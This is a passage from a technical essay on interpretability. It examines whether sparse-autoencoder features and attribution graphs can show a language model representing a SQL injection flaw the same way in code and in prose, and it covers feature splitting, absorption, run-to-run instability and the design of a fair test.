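This contrasts with the translated prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the studies measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues counted neurons and attention heads, while Lindsey and colleagues counted features, each of which can be spread over many neurons. Code and prose should also be easier to unify than pictures and text, because they use the same tokens and models learn from both together. The models Nikankin and colleagues studied use a separate image encoder to convert pictures into vectors. Even so, a comparison of code and prose should report the overlap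 for each part of the prompt, because prompts that end with the same question and answer will share some features for that reason alone.

### The missing pair of graphs

No study published by early December 2026 appears to compare attribution graphs for the same flaw written in code and described in prose. The closest is *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026), which used graph-building software on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 while the model classified 472 C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. The study did not include prose versions of the flaws.

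Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on attention heads that respond to safe code, and classifies a function as vulnerable when these heads don't respond. If so, the model may need to process flaws in code and prose differently, because a sentence about a flaw usually states that something is wrong, while the flawed code may only lack a safe pattern.

Their evidence may be flawed too, because the vulnerable functions could simply have been longer than the safe ones. Vulnerable functions produced several times as many active values as safe ones, with averages of roughly 25,000 to 220,000 per layer. The model's vector at each token has only 2,304 numbers, so these totals presumably cover all the tokens in a function and would grow with its length.

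The missing experiment could start with the two versions of the login code and the two matching sentences about the login page. The sentences should stop before saying what a visitor could do, so that the model can't copy its answer from the text. All four prompts would end with the question "Is this login page secure?", and each graph would trace the difference between the model's scores for "No" and "Yes".

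The researcher would first look for features that appear in both flawed graphs, lie on a path from the flaw to the answer, and are absent or weak in both safe graphs. The researcher would then try a swap like the ones between languages, adding the features from the flawed sentence while the model reads the repaired code. This should change the model's answer to "No". If the swap works only from one sentence to another, the features are probably specific to prose.

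A random control is essential, because strong interventions can change an answer for many reasons. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) is a good example. Birardi and Paulo grouped features in Gemma 2 graphs by how they responded to varied prompts, then swapped the groups to change the model's answers to factual questions. Swapping the groups for US states and their cities and capitals produced the intended capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers and 4.2% for features chosen only for their influence. The method succeeded in only 18.9% of cases for painters, so a failed swap between code and prose would not be conclusive.

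*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides public software for training cross-layer transcoders and building attribution graphs, and notes that few studies have used such transcoders so far. It reports training one for a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight graphics processors. The comparison needs a model that answers all four prompts correctly, and a model that small may not recognize an injection flaw reliably.

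One pair of graphs would show only that sharing is possible, so the researcher would have to repeat the test with other flaws, different variable names and reworded sentences. If Al Atiiq and colleagues are right about how models judge code, the shared features might represent safe practice instead of the flaw. The researcher should therefore also try the reverse swap, adding features from the safe sentence while the model reads the flawed code, to see whether the model answers "Yes".

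## How a dictionary can hide a shared concept or suggest a false one

A researcher might build attribution graphs for a flawed program and for a sentence about the same flaw, and find no feature that appears in both. The model might represent the flaw separately in code and prose, or it might represent it the same way in both while the dictionary has a separate feature for each. A dictionary can also wrongly suggest a shared concept when a feature with a broad label tracks the concept in only one domain.

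### How the sparsity penalty can split a concept

Suppose a model has a direction $c$ for a flaw and uses it in both code and prose. It also has a direction $d_{code}$ for code and a direction $d_{prose}$ for prose. All three have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The flaw then appears as

$$x_{code} = c + d_{code} \qquad\qquad x_{prose} = c + d_{prose}$$

An SAE could learn one feature for each of the three directions. Rebuilding either vector would take two features with strength 1 each, so the strength that the penalty counts would be 2. But the SAE could also learn merged features:

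$$m_{code} = \frac{c + d_{code}}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad m_{prose} = \frac{c + d_{prose}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Now a single feature with strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, rebuilds each vector. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is 29% lower, so training favours the merged features. Training a TopK SAE also favours merging, because a merged feature uses one of the K places instead of two.

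The resulting dictionary has a feature for the flaw in code and another for the flaw in prose, with a cosine of 0.5 between them. It has no shared feature, even though the model uses the same $c$ in both domains.

Testing $m_{code}$ on prose would not reveal this. If the encoder uses the same direction, flawed code gives 1.41, while repaired code, which has only $d_{code}$, and prose about the flaw both give 0.71. Any threshold high enough to stop the feature from firing on repaired code therefore also stops it from firing on prose about the flaw. The researcher would see a reliable detector of flawed code and conclude that the model represents the flaw as specific to code.

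Subtraction avoids this problem because $(c + d_{code}) - d_{code}$ and $(c + d_{prose}) - d_{prose}$ both equal $c$. Computing a concept direction from matched pairs can therefore reveal a shared representation that the dictionary has split.

The cosine between the merged features depends on how strong the concept is compared with the domain. If the concept has strength $a$ and the domain has strength $b$, the cosine is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$. It is 0.8 when the concept is twice as strong as the domain and 0.2 when it is half as strong, even though the shared part is the same in both cases.

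This example has only one concept per text, which makes merging look better than it usually is. If a program also contains a loop, its vector is $c + l + d_{code}$, where $l$ stands for the loop. Adding the merged features for the flaw and the loop counts $d_{code}$ twice. The best combination of the two misses a ninth of the vector's squared length, whereas separate features rebuild it exactly. Real text contains many concepts, so an SAE may be more likely to merge a flaw with something that regularly accompanies it in code, such as joined strings, than with code in general.

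### Dictionary size and the frequency of a concept

For $K$ concepts that occur in both domains, the separate dictionary needs $K + 2$ features, one for each concept and one for each domain. The merged dictionary needs $2K + 2$, because each concept takes two features and text with none of the concepts still needs the two domain features. With 1,000 concepts, the separate dictionary needs 1,002 features and the merged one needs 2,002.

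A dictionary with 1,500 features can't split all of these concepts. Each split takes one extra feature and lowers the penalty every time the concept occurs, so training should split the most common concepts first. Small dictionaries should therefore have more shared features than large ones. Splitting a concept into a code feature and a prose feature would be a form of feature splitting, like the splitting of Claude 3 Sonnet's San Francisco feature into eleven features for different aspects of the city. The unsafe code feature comes from the smallest of that model's three dictionaries, and no one has published work tracing it into the larger ones.

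A dictionary must also be larger to include rarer concepts. The rule that Templeton and colleagues found implies that a dictionary needs about a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Suppose a flaw occurs once in a million tokens, nine times out of ten in code. A dictionary would need about 1 million working features to include one for the flaw in any form, about 1.1 million to include one for the flaw in code, and about 10 million to include one for the flaw in prose. Of Claude 3 Sonnet's three dictionaries, the smallest (about 1.0 million working features) might have a shared feature, the middle one (2.7 million) a feature for the flaw in code only, and the largest (12 million) a separate feature for each domain. Applying the rule to flaws is a guess, but the example shows how three dictionaries for the same model could lead to three different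 conclusions.

Even if the middle dictionary had no feature for the flaw in prose, its reconstruction could still preserve the flaw through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, features for mistakes and for database security might together represent the flaw in prose.

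Using a small dictionary to avoid this problem can create another, because the dictionary may suggest a shared concept that the model doesn't have. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes hedging, in which a dictionary with too few features merges different concepts that tend to occur together. For example, insecure code and talk of hackers often appear on the same web page, so a small dictionary might give them one feature even if the model represents them separately.

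### When a narrow feature replaces a broad one

Splitting can also leave gaps in a feature that otherwise seems to work. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when one concept always implies another. They trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known directions, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. They then changed the data so that direction 1 occurred only with direction 0. The SAE's feature for direction 0 stopped firing whenever direction 1 was present, and the feature for direction 1 represented both directions instead. This lowered the sparsity penalty because one feature was active rather than two.

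The same thing happens in real models. One dictionary for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has a feature that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". A different feature fires on "short", and its direction contains a small "starts with S" component. That component is about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating the "short" feature impaired the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

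They call this absorption and found it in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The review reports average rates of up to about 0.35, rising with dictionary size and sparsity.

If a dictionary has a general feature for security flaws and a narrow one for SQL injection in Python, the narrow feature may fire in place of the general one, because every SQL injection is a security flaw. The general feature could still fire on prose about flaws and on rarer flaws in code. But SQL injection is the flaw researchers are most likely to try, and a test whose only code examples were SQL injections would wrongly suggest that the general feature is specific to prose.

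Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a probe on a single feature and then adding a second. For words starting with L, the second feature improved the probe sharply because one feature covered uppercase L and the other lowercase. Researchers could run the same test on a mixture of flawed code and prose about flaws. An improvement would show that the two features cover different parts of the mixture, but not whether the model has a common representation underlying both.

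### One concept on two directions in vision-language models

The closest evidence on real data comes from models such as CLIP, which map images and captions into a shared vector space so that a picture ends up near its caption. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on four such models. Almost every feature fired only on images or only on text, yet many of the features' directions were nearly useless for telling an image vector from a text vector.

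Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to how an SAE decides which features are active. Image and text vectors lie in different regions of the space, so one kind can regularly exceed a feature's cut-off while the other falls just short, even if the feature's direction has little to do with the difference between the two kinds. The gap between 1.41 and 0.71 in the worked example is similar.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, measured how far apart the image and text directions for the same concept are. They trained one SAE on images and another on text, then found the image feature and the text feature that best detected each of 65 kinds of object that people had labelled in photographs, such as elephants. The average cosine distance between the two features was 0.511 (a cosine similarity of about 0.49). Features from two SAEs trained on the same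 kind of input were closer together, so differences between training runs don't fully explain the gap.

Their mathematical analysis agrees with the count of features above. If an SAE has at least twice as many features as there are concepts, the best reconstruction gives each concept one feature for images and one for text. If it has fewer, some directions must share a feature, and the SAE tends to group directions at small angles to each other, whether or not they represent the same concept. When a concept's two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a shared feature halfway between them fails to reconstruct a quarter of each vector's squared length.

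Lee and colleagues conclude that these models represent one concept in different directions. But the merged features in the worked example also have a cosine of 0.5, so the result doesn't rule out a common component.

To fix this, they train the two SAEs separately and then match features that are active on the same image-caption pairs. With matched features, the correct caption ranked first for 16.0% of images, compared with 6.1% for a single SAE trained on both images and captions. The same method could work for programs and their descriptions. However, features for a shared topic would also be active together, so each match would still need testing on safe programs and harmless sentences.

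The vision-language studies may overstate the problem for code and prose, which a language model processes with the same layers. In apparent contrast to those studies, Claude 3 Sonnet's features responded to images as well as text, but the SAEs were trained only on text, so they could not learn separate features for images. They were trained on both code and prose and could learn separate features for each, so the image results may overstate how often the same feature would respond to a concept in both.

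### Features that miss what their labels describe

Readers may wrongly assume that a feature labeled "security vulnerability" covers both code and prose, because the label mentions neither. In their study of feature sensitivity, Tian and colleagues showed that features can fail to activate even on close imitations of the text they normally respond to. To check whether the imitations were at fault, they had people compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with real examples that activate it. People rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% when the texts were genuine examples.

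Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. It was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, whose features missed about one imitation in seven.

These figures probably make features for security flaws look better than they are. Tian and colleagues included only features that fired on at least 15 passages in two million tokens and still fired when those passages were cut to about 20 tokens. These requirements excluded 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature dictionaries. A feature for an uncommon flaw, or for one that depends on a line much earlier in the program, would probably not have qualified.

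Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested what happens when the form of a text changes but its meaning doesn't. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one to the other without loss. Karne ran the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with paraphrases that native speakers had checked.

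Overall, the features carried over fairly well. The active features of an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase overlapped by 0.39 on average, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Karne then selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose labels described a topic. The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

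| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average for Serbian is 30.1%, about four times the figure for English. One feature labelled "diseases and conditions" fired on a sentence about infectious diseases in English, Russian and Cyrillic Serbian, but not on the same Serbian sentence in Latin letters.

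The selection favored English and Russian, since every feature had already fired on some version of the sentence in those languages. Karne therefore treats the gap between Serbian and the other two as an upper bound. Neither Serbian version had this advantage, so the comparison between alphabets is fair. At layer 53, features failed to fire on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin version. Karne also recorded only the features active on the last token, so some features counted as missing may have fired earlier in the sentence.

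Karne suggests that features work best on the forms a model saw most often in training, since Serbian is much rarer online than English or Russian. If so, a feature for an obscure flaw could miss it in either code or prose, whichever contains or discusses it less. Switching alphabets also alters a text far less than replacing a program with a description does, so there is little reason to trust a label across code and prose until someone has tested it on both.

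### Features that change between training runs

A feature that looks shared may also be a product of one training run. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared their features with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both best matched the same feature in the larger run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

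In Gemma 2, the share of recovered features rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that spreads its limit over a batch of tokens. With a standard SAE, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3% over the same range. Reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token run, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

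Two features can have a moderate cosine with nothing obvious in common. In one of the paper's examples, the best match in the larger run for a feature that responds to medical topics such as cancer is a feature that responds to mathematical expressions, code snippets and formatting symbols. The average cosine for the pair was between 0.4 and 0.6, similar to that of the merged features in the worked example, which have a cosine of 0.5 because they share a concept.

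Whereas Ghosh and colleagues changed the amount of data, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) changed only the random starting point in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none.

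The unstable features fired less often, had little effect on the model's predictions and mostly responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. However, each run's unstable features together covered much the same part of the activation space as those of other runs, using a different set of directions.

For example, one run might learn $c$ as a separate feature while another learns the merged features $m_{code}$ and $m_{prose}$. The cosine between $c$ and $m_{code}$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, so Gerasimov and colleagues' rule would count them as the same feature, although $c$ is shared and $m_{code}$ is specific to code. A researcher who wants to know whether a shared feature is reproducible therefore has to repeat the tests on code and prose for each run, not just compare directions.

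The features that matter most here are probably the least stable. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared five runs with 4,096 features each. The average similarity of matched features was 0.16 overall but 0.92 for the 512 most heavily used. Some of the rarely used features still had a clear meaning, such as yaks. A feature for one kind of security flaw would probably be rarely used too, unlike one for a colour like red.

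### A fair test

A fair test needs four sets of texts: flawed code, repaired code, prose about the flaw, and prose on the same topic without it. The code should have no comments and no telling names, so that shared vocabulary can't explain the result. The SQL injection example then becomes

```python
x = input()
s = "SELECT a FROM t WHERE b = '" + x + "'"
k.execute(s)
```

and the repaired version is

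```python
x = input()
s = "SELECT a FROM t WHERE b = %s"
k.execute(s, (x,))
```

A prose description of the flaw might be "The page pastes whatever a visitor types straight into the database command." A control could be "The page looks up each visitor in the database and shows the date of their last visit." Neither sentence contains words like "attack" or "unsafe".

Every repair of this kind adds a placeholder, so the safe code should include programs that join strings harmlessly, for example by adding a fixed word to a command. The texts should also be similar in length, because a longer text gives a feature more chances to fire.

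The scoring could follow *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which uses two measures to test features for kinds of reasoning, such as backtracking. Cue-free recall is how often a feature fires when the reasoning is present without the usual words for it. Cue-only rejection is how often the feature does not fire when those words appear without the reasoning. For flaws, cue-only rejection could be tested on repaired code with a variable called `unsafe_query`.

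These scores depended heavily on the choice of SAE. An SAE trained on averages over whole chunks of text had a cue-free recall of 66% for backtracking, while both SAEs trained on single tokens scored below 5%. A security flaw is also often spread over several tokens, so if single-token SAE features fail the test, a chunk-level SAE is worth trying before concluding that the model lacks the concept. The information may instead be spread over many features, which Ma and colleagues leave open as a possibility for reasoning.

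Suppose a researcher has chosen a feature using other texts and now tries it on 100 texts of each kind. These numbers are invented:

| Domain | Fires when the flaw is present | Fires when the flaw is absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 points |
| Prose | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 10 points |

The feature detects the flaw in code but only the topic in prose, where it fires almost as often without the flaw, so it is not a shared feature. A researcher who looked only at the first column of results would miss this, because the feature does respond to both flawed code and prose about flaws.

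With 100 texts of each kind, the margin of error is about 11 points for code and 13 for prose, so the difference in prose could be zero. The researcher would need about 350 texts of each kind to reliably detect a true difference of 10 points. The difference between the domains is much clearer, at 50 points with a margin of about 17.

The researcher should also report the AUROC for each domain, because a feature may be consistently weaker in prose than in code and still do well at separating prose that contains the concept from prose that doesn't.

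If the feature had instead not activated on any of the prose, the dictionary might have split the concept into separate features for code and prose. The researcher could look for a second feature that detects the flaw only in prose, and repeat the test with smaller dictionaries and other training runs. The most informative check would be to compute a concept direction from the code pairs and test it on the prose. If that direction separates the two kinds of prose while no single feature does, the model represents something shared between code and prose that the dictionary missed.

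### Removing the shared features

Passing this test would show that a feature tracks the flaw in both domains, but not that the model uses it. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) also examined whether models use the features they share across human languages. They studied the 8-billion-parameter models Llama 3 and Aya in 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe on the middle layer to detect the concept. They then estimated which 32 SAE features most influenced each probe.

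Up to half of these features were the same across languages for a given concept. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the probes in Llama 3 fell to 61%, near chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. They had ranked features partly by the strength of their effect, so it is not surprising that the top quarter accounted for most of the drop.

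They also steered single features while the model translated sentences. This often changed the intended property, such as turning a singular into a plural, and rarely changed other grammatical properties. But some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote. A probe shows that information is available in the activations, but the model may not use it in the same way the probe does.

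For security flaws, a researcher could train one probe on flawed and repaired code and another on the two kinds of prose. The researcher could then find the features that most influence each probe and ablate three groups in turn: features that influence both probes, only the code probe, or only the prose probe. If the model relies on shared features, ablating the first group should make both probes less accurate, while ablating either of the other groups should mainly affect one probe. Ablating the same number of other features with similar strength would show how much accuracy to expect to lose from any intervention.

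The model's own answers should count for more than the probe results. After each ablation, the researcher could ask the model whether the program or the page described is secure. As Hoang and colleagues point out, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction already changes the model's output, so each ablation should be compared with the full reconstruction rather than the original activations.

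Because $m_{code}$ merges the signal for the flaw with the signal that the text is code, ablating it removes both. The model might then answer badly only because it has lost the second signal, so the researcher should check that the model can still name the programming language after the ablation.

Removing $c$ itself would be a more direct test. The researcher could compute a direction for the flaw by subtracting the model's activations on repaired code from those on flawed code, then remove that direction from its activations as it reads prose. If the model no longer recognises the flaw in the sentence but still answers other questions about the page correctly, it uses the same direction in both domains, whether or not any dictionary has a feature for it.
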